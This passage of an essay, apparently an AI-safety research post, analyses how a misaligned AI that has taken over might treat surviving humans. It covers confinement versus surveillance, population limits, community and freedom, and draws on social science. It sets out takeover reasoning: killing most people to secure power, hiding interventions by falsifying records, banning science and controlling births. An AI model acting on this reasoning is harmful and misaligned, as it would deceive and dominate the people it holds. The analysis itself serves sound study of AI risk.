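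The last row matters because Greenblatt's idea of slight concern includes concern as small as a trillionth. An AI with concern that weak might keep people fed and housed but not let them move about freely, even if a rival could do only limited damage.

The custodian could also reduce the risk by watching more closely. Suppose doubling the resources for monitoring always halved the risk. Starting from Christiano's limits, the custodian would do best with about 32 times as much monitoring, which would bring both *p* and *m* to about 32 trillionths. Their sum would be about a sixteenth of a billionth, so a custodian that valued freedom at a billionth would allow it. People could go where they liked, but under far closer observation. More monitoring might not be enough if some risk remained however closely the custodian watched, such as one from a flaw shared by all the guards.

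The model assumes the custodian treats a small chance of losing everything as equal to a certain loss of the same expected size. A risk-averse custodian would have to value human freedom more before allowing it. The model also measures the risk over the whole future. If free people had a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival each year, the chance over a million years would be about one in a thousand.

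Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It treats freedom as all or nothing, but a custodian could allow travel and ban only chip-making. Christiano's figure also covers any trouble from humanity, including what confined people could cause, so the risk added by freedom would be smaller. An AI that respected people's boundaries on principle might not weigh their freedom against its own safety.

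### Before and after the custodian is secure

Christiano thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, though it would make almost no difference to a very powerful one. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says a tiny motive to keep people alive could prevent deaths from industrial growth, but probably not killings that helped an AI gain or keep power. An AI that had taken over without becoming completely dominant might improve its chances of staying in power by killing most people.

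If free people had a 1% chance of overthrowing such an AI, it would accept that risk only if it valued their freedom at more than 1% of everything it controlled. Greenblatt guesses there is perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would care enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive, which he counts as a large motivation. But a motivation worth exactly a thousandth of its resources would be ten times too weak to justify the risk of leaving people free. If people remained dangerous even in confinement, the same reasoning could lead the AI to kill them.

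An AI without secure control might also need people. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer of them could help it keep human allies for a time. If it relied on people to run power stations and ports, it would have to let them travel and talk to one another. Some people might therefore be freer in the first few years than later, when robots could do the work.

As a custodian became stronger, it would have less to lose to a rival, even if people were as likely as ever to build one. Once its probes were on their way to other galaxies, a rival built on Earth would start behind them and could travel no faster than light. The rival might seize the Solar System and still have only a tiny part of what the custodian could reach, unless it could take over distant machines by sending them messages.

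But the custodian might not relax its restrictions even then. If Salib is right that AIs would avoid improving themselves, it might stay about as capable as it was at the takeover, while free people kept learning and narrowed the gap. The custodian would then have a reason to keep the ban on advanced science for as long as it existed.

The custodian could also put off lifting a restriction indefinitely, because it can lift the restriction later but may be unable to undo a rival AI. Suppose it values a million years of human freedom at a billionth of what it would lose to a rival, so that each year is worth a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of that loss. It would then wait another year whenever doing so reduced the risk of the loss by more than a quadrillionth. A delay of 80 years would be trivial to the custodian but would take up the whole lifetime of someone born just after the takeover.

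In the comments on his post, Soares said it was unlikely that humanity would survive but stay confined to the Solar System with primitive technology forever. The participant who suggested the guards answered that a custodian could avoid both restrictions using few resources. That seems right if the custodian was willing to put guards in every laboratory and spacecraft, so that people could use advanced technology but only with guards present.

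### Closed borders or constant watching

An AI that spared humans could stop them from threatening it by confining them where they couldn't build a rival, or by letting them go anywhere and watching everything they did.

Confinement could leave people much of their privacy. The custodian would have to control what was inside the border at the start and check whatever crossed it later, but it wouldn't need to look into anyone's home. A circular territory with 1,000 square metres for each person now alive would have a border of about 10,000 kilometres, or 1.2 millimetres per person. Quadrupling the territory would only double the border, so a custodian that guarded only the border could give people plenty of room.

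People in a large territory with ore, power stations and universities could eventually make chips. To leave them unwatched, the AI would have to keep out heavy industry and perhaps much of science. People there could still farm, make music, argue about religion and keep secrets, and the AI could supply medicine. But an engineer who wanted to build a better computer would lose the work she cared about most.

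That engineer would probably prefer free movement under total surveillance. She could run a laboratory and attend conferences on other continents, and her guards would interfere only if her work came too close to a rival AI. The closed territory would be better for a couple who wanted an hour alone, or for anyone who wanted to keep a private diary. Neither arrangement is clearly better, and a custodian that asked people what they wanted might offer both.

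The custodian could also install simple sensors that recognised large amounts of computing and recorded nothing else, much as a smoke alarm detects smoke but not conversation. This would let people travel and still keep most of their privacy. But people would study the sensors and look for ways round them, as Soares would expect, so the custodian would have to accept more risk than with guards who understood everything they saw.

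An AI might not need to watch uploaded humans to confine them. In the sealed worlds that Nesov proposed, they could think and plan unobserved because nothing they built could get out, but the AI would have to trust the seal completely.

### How people behave under surveillance

Total surveillance would do less harm if people forgot about it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, on the assumption that they would not. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes a central watchtower that prisoners can always see, though they never know whether a guard is watching them. The design relies on a *chilling effect*, in which people avoid doing even lawful things because someone may be watching.

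The best-known evidence for such an effect online comes from Wikipedia. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, analysed 81 million views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The data covered 32 months before and after June 2013, when the press revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Average monthly views fell by about a fifth after the revelations. A statistical model that allowed for earlier trends put the immediate drop at just under 25%, excluding the article on Hamas, whose traffic had soared during two wars in Gaza. Views had been rising each month before the revelations, but afterwards they declined.

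Some of that drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since overall traffic to English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month. Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on domestic security agencies. In one analysis, traffic fell by 26% for the terrorism articles and 19% for the security articles. After a further statistical correction, the drops were 25% and 7%, so the immediate chilling effect could be anywhere from 7 to 18 percentage points. The lasting decline is better evidence, because the comparison articles showed no similar change in trend. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney later called his evidence "clear and compelling", which seems a little strong for the immediate drop.

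Later experiments randomly chose who received reminders of surveillance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks, some of which included accounts of how companies and governments collect data. People felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details when they had just seen more of this material than usual. But those who saw more of it over the whole six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw less, so the effect may fade between reminders. The experiment did not measure whether people changed their behavior.

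For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government has intercepted internet traffic. Reminding them of government surveillance reduced the share of sensitive questions they answered by about three percentage points. The drop was about six points among people who followed foreign media and one point among those who didn't. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect.

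These effects are fairly small, and some other studies found even less. Festic and colleagues report that Mak and colleagues found no direct chilling effect on political expression from Hong Kong's national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy and became more politically active. People living under a custodian might likewise carry on with most of their lives.

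However, the experiments measure what a *reminder* of surveillance adds for people who already know about it. They can't show how someone who had never been watched would behave, and no participant faced an observer that saw everything. According to *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating*, an earlier experiment found that visible cameras made some people more helpful, but only in behaviour that the cameras could record. Under total surveillance, people could no longer behave differently out of sight.

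Targeted surveillance may do more harm than general surveillance, especially to groups. A UN study of people in 84 countries, including journalists and human rights defenders, found that surveillance damaged their ability to organise and sustain movements, Computer Weekly reported in 2026. A custodian looking for people who might build a rival would presumably watch groups of capable engineers most closely.

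Karpa's finding about encryption also bears on whether people would recover once a custodian stopped watching them. The custodian could truthfully tell them that it had switched off every sensor, but they would have no way to check. In *Big brother*, an experiment on how surveillance affects vision, 18 of 24 participants in the unmonitored group reported at least a mild feeling that someone was watching them. People who had spent years under an AI's guards would probably find that feeling harder to lose.

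### Monitoring that nobody notices

A custodian could avoid chilling effects by hiding its sensors, since those effects depend on people believing they are watched. But people would still lose their privacy, because they would in fact be watched. A tenant whose landlord has hidden a camera in her bathroom has lost her privacy even if she never finds the camera.

Some people might not mind being watched by an observer that never gossiped, judged or used what it learned, because it would do little of the harm that privacy usually protects them from. But a custodian that monitored people for security would have to use what it learned to protect itself, for example by stopping them from building a rival AI.

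The AI could disguise its interventions as fires, equipment failures and lost shipments. One failed project would not reveal the AI's involvement, but over several generations people would notice that every attempt to build a powerful computer ended in an accident. The AI would have to falsify records to hide the pattern, or steer people away from such projects before they began. It could stay hidden more easily by keeping dangerous materials out of reach, but that would bring back the restrictions on movement and industry that surveillance was supposed to make unnecessary.

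## Community and meaningful activity at a keeper's discretion

A custodian that no longer treated people as a threat could still house them together without giving them a community. Suppose it chose 500 people at random from around the world and housed them in one comfortable building. They would have plenty of neighbours, but many couldn't talk to one another, and they would have no schools, courts or history in common.

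Spared humans might build a community in time. They would need enough people to fill different roles, and parents and teachers who stayed with the young long enough to pass on what they knew. They would also need the power to make and enforce common rules, which a custodian could take away without meaning to. Suppose the residents share water for their gardens by rota. One gardener asks the custodian for more and gets it, others do the same, and soon nobody follows the rota. The custodian has been kind to every gardener, but the residents no longer make decisions about water together.

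The kind of helper Christiano imagines, which asks people what they want, would have difficulty when a group and its members want different things. If it always sided with the group, it would support councils that bully people, but if it always sided with individuals, no council could collect a tax or punish a thief.

Meaningful activity requires projects that people choose for themselves, with results that last. A woman who spends a summer building a footbridge has little to show for it if the custodian replaces the bridge overnight with a better one. Some activities would still be worthwhile alongside a far more capable AI. People still play chess although computers can beat all of them, and a girl may want her father to tell the bedtime story even if a machine tells it better. Medicine is a harder case because a custodian that cures every disease leaves doctors with nothing to do. Most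 doctors would presumably still prefer that to a custodian that lets patients die by withholding cures to keep doctors busy.

### How many people a culture needs

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that a small, isolated population can lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians had lost, or never developed, bone tools, warm clothing, fishing nets and boomerangs.

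In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next learners copy the best of them. The average skill changes in each round of learning by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. A skill lasts only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, about 83 learners are enough. If α is ten times β, it takes about 12,400. Only a large group will regularly produce someone good enough to make up for everyone else's mistakes.

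Henrich estimated that 4,000 Tasmanians would include 800 to 1,000 learners of any one skill, since men and women did different work and children didn't count. If a fifth of the people a custodian kept were learners, the model would give these limits:

| People kept | Learners | Hardest skill that lasts (α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 8.2 billion | 1.64 billion | 21.8 |

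In the model, the first hundredfold increase in population nearly doubles the difficulty of the skills people can keep. The population must then grow another 164,000-fold to slightly more than double that difficulty again. The model can't be used to calculate a minimum population, however, because nobody has measured its parameters α and β for real crafts.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and its account of Tasmania. They show that population size stops mattering if people copy only a parent or do what most others do. People can also practise more when they lose a gifted teacher. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and they were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians kept producing. Of the eight studies they found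 that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, only two supported the predicted link with complex culture.

In reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learners who usually copy their parents but sometimes copy a more skilled person need the same minimum population, and only gain or lose skills more slowly. They also say that what matters is how many people share information, which a census of one group doesn't measure if its members learn from neighbouring groups. On this view, if a curious AI kept five million people in a thousand separate communities, each community would count as a population of 5,000.

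Tasmania now looks like weak evidence that population size affects technology, and Henrich and colleagues left it for a separate paper. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages. Vaesen and colleagues, who include Collard, suggest that such results may reflect specialisation rather than the number of learners, since larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters. The distinction would hardly matter for people under a custodian, because a settlement of 500 would have few learners and few specialists.

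Experiments have tested the idea on a tiny scale. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, defended a 2013 experiment in which 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net that earned more. After each of 15 trials, they could see the others' scores and study one of their designs. Larger groups were more likely to be making both items at the end, and they had improved the arrowheads.

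Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse, because too many of them had given up on nets for their size. Derex replied that they had miscalculated how many groups should be expected to do so. He estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If players acted independently, the chance that nobody made a net would be 0.8², or 64%, in a pair, but 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, in a group of 16. The results were consistent with this. Larger groups may therefore have kept the skill because they had more people who might keep it, and the data didn't clearly show that each member became better at it.

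In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi also found an advantage for larger groups when 80 participants worked on jigsaw puzzles. But experiments with such small groups can't show whether a few hundred people would be enough.

### A few hundred people or billions

A keeper could prevent most losses of skill with recordings and tireless teachers. People would keep the skills it chose to teach, but if it left out a subject, such as the history of revolutions, they would have no one else to learn it from.

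Recordings also can't replace other people. If 500 people lived to 80 and their numbers stayed constant, about six children would be born each year, so a child would grow up with about five others of the same age. If one person in a thousand had a particular interest, the settlement would probably have at most one such person, while a population of 8.2 billion would have about eight million. Anyone who fell out with the council would have nowhere else to go. Among billions, people can move to a town with different rules, and councils have a reason to treat them well because they might leave.

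Small settlements have advantages too. Each vote counts for more, and if the custodian does little, the only midwife or well-digger can be sure that her work matters. Many people would be happy in such a place if they had some choice about living there. However, a population of a few hundred may be too small for long-term genetic health.

### A mouse colony with plenty of food

The best-known warning about a life in which somebody else provides everything is an experiment on mice. Calhoun's 1973 article *Death Squared* describes a pen called Universe 25, which was 2.57 metres square. Its 256 nest boxes could house 3,840 mice, and its food hoppers could feed 9,500 without crowding. There were no predators, and the mice could not get out.

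Calhoun put four pairs of mice in the enclosure in July 1968. After the first litters, the population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620. Of these, 150 were adults living in 14 organised groups. The other 470 were young mice that would soon want places in those groups, but very few were available. Males that failed to win a place gathered in the middle of the floor and sometimes attacked one another. Territorial males stopped defending the nests, so nursing females became aggressive and drove out their own young too early.

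The population of Calhoun's mouse colony peaked at 2,200, with a fifth of the nest boxes usually empty. No mouse born after day 600 survived. Many males in the last generation, whom Calhoun's team called "the beautiful ones", never fought or courted, and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming. When his colleague Halsey Marsden moved mice into uncrowded pens, they still hardly bred. The colony had died out by spring 1973, according to Distillations.

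Calhoun thought that what happened to his mice could also happen to humans if far more people were able to fill social roles than there were roles. In his view, people would become violent and then lose the ability to create and use ideas, as the mice had lost the ability to raise young. If he was right, a custodian that did all the work could do great harm even while keeping everyone healthy, because people would have food but no place in society, like the surplus mice.

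The essay *Mouse Utopia* gives several reasons to doubt this account. Calhoun published few details, and the name Universe 25 suggests he ran many other experiments, not all of which ended this way. His eight founders probably came from a single inbred strain, so harmful genes could have made their descendants sterile. Disease is another possible cause. The essay claims Calhoun never checked for it, but he reported taking bacterial cultures when the pen was most crowded. Those cultures wouldn't have detected a virus. Genes or a lasting infection could also explain why Marsden's mice failed to breed after they left the crowd.

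Two other researchers ran similar experiments, and neither saw a collapse. For a 1966 thesis, Kessler started with 16 pairs of mice from four strains. They became extremely crowded and many of their young died, but the population levelled off, and mice he moved to emptier pens bred normally. In Hammock's main experiment of 1971, the population stopped growing at a low density.

Even if Universe 25 had worked as Calhoun believed, it would be a poor forecast for humans. At its peak it held about 330 mice per square metre, while a custodian could easily give each person 1,000 square metres. Unlike mice, people can also invent new roles. Those who can't join the council can start a choir or a rival party, if the custodian lets them. The comparison is closest for a shelter where the population keeps growing, nobody can leave and the custodian forbids new organisations.

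### Unfree under a kind custodian

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people kept by an AI would be unfree even if it treated them very well. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, for whom one agent *dominates* another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A democracy can tax its citizens without dominating them because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A benevolent dictator still dominates people because they can act as they like only while he allows it.

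Sparrow criticizes the hope that developers could build a superintelligence that cares about people, so his argument applies with even more force to a misaligned custodian. He considers an AI that asks people what they want and carries out their decisions, much as Christiano's helper would. It could stop asking at any time, and people couldn't make it start again. He therefore thinks that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

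Pettit also tests whether people are free by asking if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to fail this test. They would try to please the AI in case it turned against them, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

### Power the custodian never uses

Two islands could have the same harvests, laws and elections for 200 years, even though a custodian on one of them had the power to cancel any election and never used it. By Pettit's definition, only the people on the island without a custodian would be free. Someone who thinks freedom means that nobody actually stops you would call both groups free. This disagreement is mainly about what freedom is, and it leaves open whether life is worse on the island with the custodian.

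Life in the community would probably be worse if people knew about the AI custodian, even if it never used its power. A councillor might ask what the custodian would think before asking what the voters wanted, and parties might compete to look obedient.

If people didn't know that the custodian could intervene, they would have no reason to flatter it or worry about it, so any harm would have to come from its power to intervene. It is hard to see how that power alone would harm someone who mainly wants to tend an orchard. But a woman who spent forty years trying to found a republic that answers to nobody else would have failed, even if she died believing that she had succeeded. Philosophers disagree about whether something she never experienced could make her life worse.

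The custodian might also change its mind. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that it starts to interfere. Someone who lives for 80 years would have a 92% chance of never being affected, but a university that its founders meant to last 1,000 years would have only a 37% chance. The risk of interference therefore threatens projects meant to outlast their founders more than it threatens most individual lives.

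One objection to Sparrow is that his standard seems to make everyone unfree, because enough citizens of a democracy could unite to strip any one of them of every right. The best answer is that those citizens would need one another's help, which each of them could refuse, while a custodian could act without anyone's help.

An unfree life can also be a good one. Young children live largely at their parents' discretion, and many have happy childhoods, while free people can be lonely or starving. Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes be wise to accept becoming an AI's pets. But his argument establishes that generous treatment can't by itself give people self-government.

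### Whether a custodian could bind itself

A custodian could break a promise to treat people well. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was designed to be incapable of wanting to. He doubts that humans could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that fixed motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what people need. A custodian might be better than humans at redesigning itself, but people would still live under rules they couldn't amend. It would do better to bind itself to stay out of their affairs than to bind itself to govern them well for ever.

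The AI could also give people a way to hurt it, such as a switch that destroyed some of its machines. If it stood to gain a billionth of its resources by breaking its word, the switch would have to be able to destroy more than a billionth. That would be a small concession, but an AI worried about organised humans might refuse it, and people could never be sure that the switch still worked.

Several AIs could hold one another to an agreement to leave people alone. This would make people safer from any single AI, but not from all of them acting together.

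Distance might protect people best. If the custodian moved everything it owned 100 light years away, nothing it sent back could arrive in less than a century, so most people alive when it left could live out their lives beyond its reach. They would have to manage without its medicine and take its word that it had left nothing behind, and humanity would still depend on its choices in the long run.

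### Motives that would leave institutions alone

An AI that respected people's boundaries would have the clearest reason to leave their councils and projects alone, including the bad ones. An AI that wanted to grant individual wishes would help people with their projects as long as they asked for tools rather than finished results. But it could gradually weaken their common rules, as it did with the water rota.

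A custodian that maximised some measure of welfare would overrule a human council whenever doing so raised the score. If people reported more satisfaction when they governed themselves, it might let them vote on matters that made no difference. It might also secretly ensure that every project succeeded, whatever people did.

An AI that studied human societies might abolish a court to see what happened. One that kept people for trade would allow self-government only if the buyer wanted it and could verify that it existed. An AI that cared only that humans continued to exist would not care whether they ran councils or built footbridges, and would probably do whatever was easiest. That could mean leaving people to govern themselves on a habitable Earth, but in a sealed shelter they could make only the rules that the AI was willing to accommodate.

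## Reproduction and population limits

Reproduction is the only part of a flourishing life that can require more and more resources, because a population that grows by even a small percentage each year will eventually outgrow any fixed supply.

### When growth would use everything

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If that rose by 1% a year, it would double about every 70 years, and it would reach a larger supply of *P* watts after *t* years, where:

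*t* = ln(*P* ÷ (2 × 10¹³)) ÷ ln(1.01)

The sunlight reaching the Earth is about 8,700 times the starting figure, so humans would need all of it in about 900 years. If the growth came entirely from population, there would then be about 70 trillion people, with two square metres of land each. Humans would need the Sun's whole output in about 3,100 years.

| Supply | Years at 1% growth | Years at 0.1% growth |
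|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 900 | 9,100 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| A billionth of the starlight in the reachable universe | 5,600 | 56,000 |

The last row uses Ord's estimate of that starlight and ignores the time people would need to travel to it. At 1% growth, an AI that gave people a billionth of its resources instead of a trillionth would delay the limit by only about 700 years. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people, which would delay the limit by about 70 years.

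People couldn't escape the limit by moving to other stars. Seventy years after they needed the whole Sun, they would need a second star, and within about 2,500 years they would need a hundred billion stars. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so they couldn't reach that many in time. A free population would therefore also have to stop growing at this rate, but its members could decide how.

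Uploads could reach the limit much sooner, because a computer can copy a mind far faster than parents can raise a child. If uploads' energy use started at humanity's present level and doubled every month, they would need the Sun's whole output in 44 months. Even a very generous custodian would therefore have to restrict copying.

### Why the limit may be a long way off

People are not having enough children to keep up 1% population growth. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. It projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century. Ten years earlier, the UN's estimate of that chance was about 30%.

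The population may peak sooner, at about nine billion around 2056. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast this in *Terra Incognita* (2026), after adding recent birth records that they think the UN has not fully taken into account. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they calculate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average. They put the replacement rate, which keeps a population stable in the long run, at about 2.20. The difference is well within measurement error, but the trend is clearer, since they found long-term declines in 219 of 236 countries and territories.

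Energy use may stop growing even earlier. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) forecasts a peak of 717 exajoules in 2035 and a fall to 672 by 2060. If energy use instead grew 1% a year after 2035, it would reach about 920 exajoules by 2060.

If fertility stayed low, a custodian might worry about having too few people. Mexico's fertility rate was 1.51 births per woman in 2025. If the whole world had about that rate, each generation would be roughly 70% as large as the one before. A population of 8.2 billion would fall to about 230 million after ten generations, or 300 years, and to about 5,000 after forty. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) warn that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction from threats that a larger one could survive.

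### How growth could return

Present fertility is a poor guide to how many children people would have under a custodian. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that long education, demanding careers and less help from relatives make it harder to have large families today. A custodian that did all the work and offered free childcare would remove most of these obstacles. In their paper's conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they say that AI or changes in the make-up of the population could alter the fertility trend.

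Longer lives would increase the population for a while but would not by themselves make it grow forever. Suppose nobody died and each generation was 70% as large as the one before. A first generation of one billion would be followed by 700 million, then 490 million, and the total would never exceed about 3.3 billion. Growth would continue only if people used their extra years to have more children. If every adult couple had one child a century and nobody died, the population would grow by nearly 0.5% a year and need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 2,000 years.

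Population growth could also return if groups that have many children pass the habit on. Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that this makes a stable world population unlikely. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa modelled how parents pass on their culture and found that high-fertility groups that keep most of their children as members make up a growing share of the population until the total rises.

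Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show why this need not happen. In the simplest version of their model, nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside. Let *F* be the number of daughters its average woman has, and *p* the share of those daughters who also choose large families. The group shrinks whenever:

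*p* × *F* < 1

If women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average and 80% of those daughters follow their mothers, 0.96 daughters per woman stay in the group. The researchers give an example in which other women have 0.33 daughters on average and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. The whole population still eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. If 90% of the high-fertility group's daughters followed their mothers, it would grow by about 9% a generation.

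American data suggest that large-family groups struggle both to keep their birth rates high and to keep their members. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s both had about 20% fewer children than their counterparts born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. But a custodian that kept people in separate communities could unintentionally bring back population growth that it would later have to limit. A girl who grew up in a closed village of large families couldn't move to a city or meet anyone who had chosen a smaller family, so she would be more likely to have a large family herself.

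### Which motives allow for children

An AI that cared only about people who already exist would have no direct reason to allow new ones, so it might keep everyone alive for a million years and never allow another birth. Soares thought that even an AI that was pseudokind in just the right way would give people only a "(small, limited, ultimately-childless) glorious transhumanist future", and he considered that outcome unlikely. He didn't explain why it would be childless, but pseudokindness as he and Christiano discuss it covers only weak agents who already exist, which excludes people not yet born.

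An AI's curiosity could also lead it to keep existing humans alive without letting them have children. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is curious only about existing things and might ban children because they would just make the world more complicated.

However, many existing people want children, and an AI that respected their preferences would have to take that into account. Once born, a child would also be an existing person with preferences. The AI's response would depend on how it had set aside resources for people.

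An AI that had promised each person a certain amount of resources would have a reason to prevent births, because each one would take more from its own project. If it had instead set aside a fixed total, it could let people have as many children as they liked and divide the total among themselves. Even if that total were a billionth of the Sun's output, about 1,000 years of 1% annual population growth would reduce each person's share to the energy people use today, and continued growth would reduce it further.

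An AI that wanted humanity to last would have to allow births, unless it could keep the same people alive indefinitely. But it might choose who became parents, or grow children without parents. If it kept humans for their variety, for example, it might forbid a couple from having a child because it already had enough people like them.

An AI that maximised human welfare could encourage or restrict births, depending on how it measured welfare. If it maximised the total, it would want more people as long as each added to it, and might pressure women to have children they didn't want. If it maximised the average, it would forbid the birth of any child it expected to be less satisfied than the average person already alive.

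An AI that respected people's boundaries would probably not set a population limit. It might give people a territory and let them decide what to do when it was full. They could agree on their own limit, but if they didn't, they might starve.

### The smallest population that could last

An AI that wanted humanity to last with as few people as possible would need to know the smallest population that could survive. Small populations lose genetic variety by chance, and relatives are more likely to have children together, which makes inherited disease more common. The rate of loss depends on the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose variety equally fast. This is usually smaller than the headcount, partly because the headcount includes children and people who never become parents. A population with effective size *Nₑ* loses 1 ÷ (2*Nₑ*) of its remaining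 genetic variety each generation.

Under the *50/500 rule*, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980, an effective size of 50 is enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 is enough to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. A population with an effective size of 50 loses about a third of its genetic variety in 40 generations, or about 1,200 years, while one of 500 loses about 4%. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues argued for raising the numbers to at least 100 and 1,000, because inbreeding harms wild animals more than earlier data had suggested. Franklin and two co-authors replied that the original rule was still valid.

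In a 2018 simulation of a starship's 6,300-year voyage to the nearest star beyond the Sun, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found that a much smaller starting crew, 98 people, was enough for every simulated voyage to succeed. But the simulation adjusted the number of births as the ship filled up and restricted births between relatives, so the crew could be this small partly because its members were not free to choose when and with whom to have children. In a settlement that stayed at 98, many children would also have no companion of the same age.

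More generally, controlling births lets a smaller population keep the same variety. If *N* people have families whose sizes vary with variance *V*, and the population stays constant, the effective size is approximately:

*Nₑ* = (4*N* − 2) ÷ (*V* + 2)

If chance alone determines family size, *V* is about 2 and the effective size is about *N*. If every couple has exactly two children, *V* is zero and the effective size is about 2*N*. A custodian could therefore maintain an effective size of 500 with about 250 people of reproductive age if it told every couple to have exactly two children, but would need about 500 if it left family size to chance.

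The custodian could also avoid the genetic problems of a small population without controlling families. It could collect sperm, eggs and embryos from billions of people at the takeover and offer them to later parents, or repair harmful genes as they appeared. People could then have the children they wanted in a settlement of almost any size. With plenty of resources, it could more simply keep a million people, who would need no genetic management.

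### Contraception and culling in zoos

Zoos face a similar problem because their animals breed and their space is limited. Many North American zoos rely mainly on contraception. Contraception can have side effects, some animals stay infertile after it ends, and animals on it miss the experience of raising young. Some European zoos instead allow breeding and kill the surplus animals.

Copenhagen Zoo made this practice famous in February 2014, when it killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius. His genes were already common in the European breeding programme, so keepers did not want him to breed. Other zoos offered to take him, but Copenhagen refused. Staff dissected him in front of visitors and fed some of the meat to the lions. Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, defended the practice partly by arguing that breeding and caring for young are a large part of an animal's natural life.

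That defence is serious for animals that don't know what will happen to their young. Treating humans the same way would be monstrous, because parents would know what awaited their children, and an AI that cared about existing people would presumably choose contraception instead. But a custodian that cared about humanity as a population could reason like the zoo. It might think it generous to let everyone raise children, and later remove the adults whose genes or skills it already had plenty of.

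Contraception would leave everyone alive and could be quite gentle. A custodian might make people infertile by default and restore their fertility on request. If it always agreed, people could have more control over when to have children than they do now, but it could refuse at any time. Owners who neuter their pets can't offer them this choice, because they can't explain it or ask what the animals want.

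### China's one-child policy

China's one-child policy is the best-known attempt to limit human births. It began nationally around 1980 and restricted most urban couples to one child, although many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl. Officials enforced it with fines, and at times with forced abortions and sterilisations.

It is hard to say how much the one-child policy reduced births. Chinese officials claim it prevented 400 million births, but China's fertility had already fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, under earlier and less strict family planning. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* reports that China's fertility fell as far in seven years as India's did in about 35. The comparison suggests that government pressure sped up the decline, but much of that pressure came before the one-child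 policy, and the two countries differed in many other ways.

The side effects of China's one-child policy are clearer. By the mid-2000s, close to 120 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, while the natural ratio is about 105. Many parents who were allowed only one or two children used ultrasound and abortion to ensure a son. South Korea also had far too few girls for a time without any such limit, so the policy was not the only cause. In a 2013 experiment, Lisa Cameron and colleagues compared people in Beijing born just before the policy with people born just after it. They concluded that growing up as an only child because of the policy had made people less trusting, more risk-averse and more pessimistic.

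The policy also penalised children born outside the rules. In 2015 the Chinese government said that about 13 million people had no household registration, which made it hard for them to attend school or see a doctor. Many of them were children whose parents had broken the birth limits. A custodian that limited births would have to decide what to do about an unauthorised child, and punishing the parents would usually hurt the child too.

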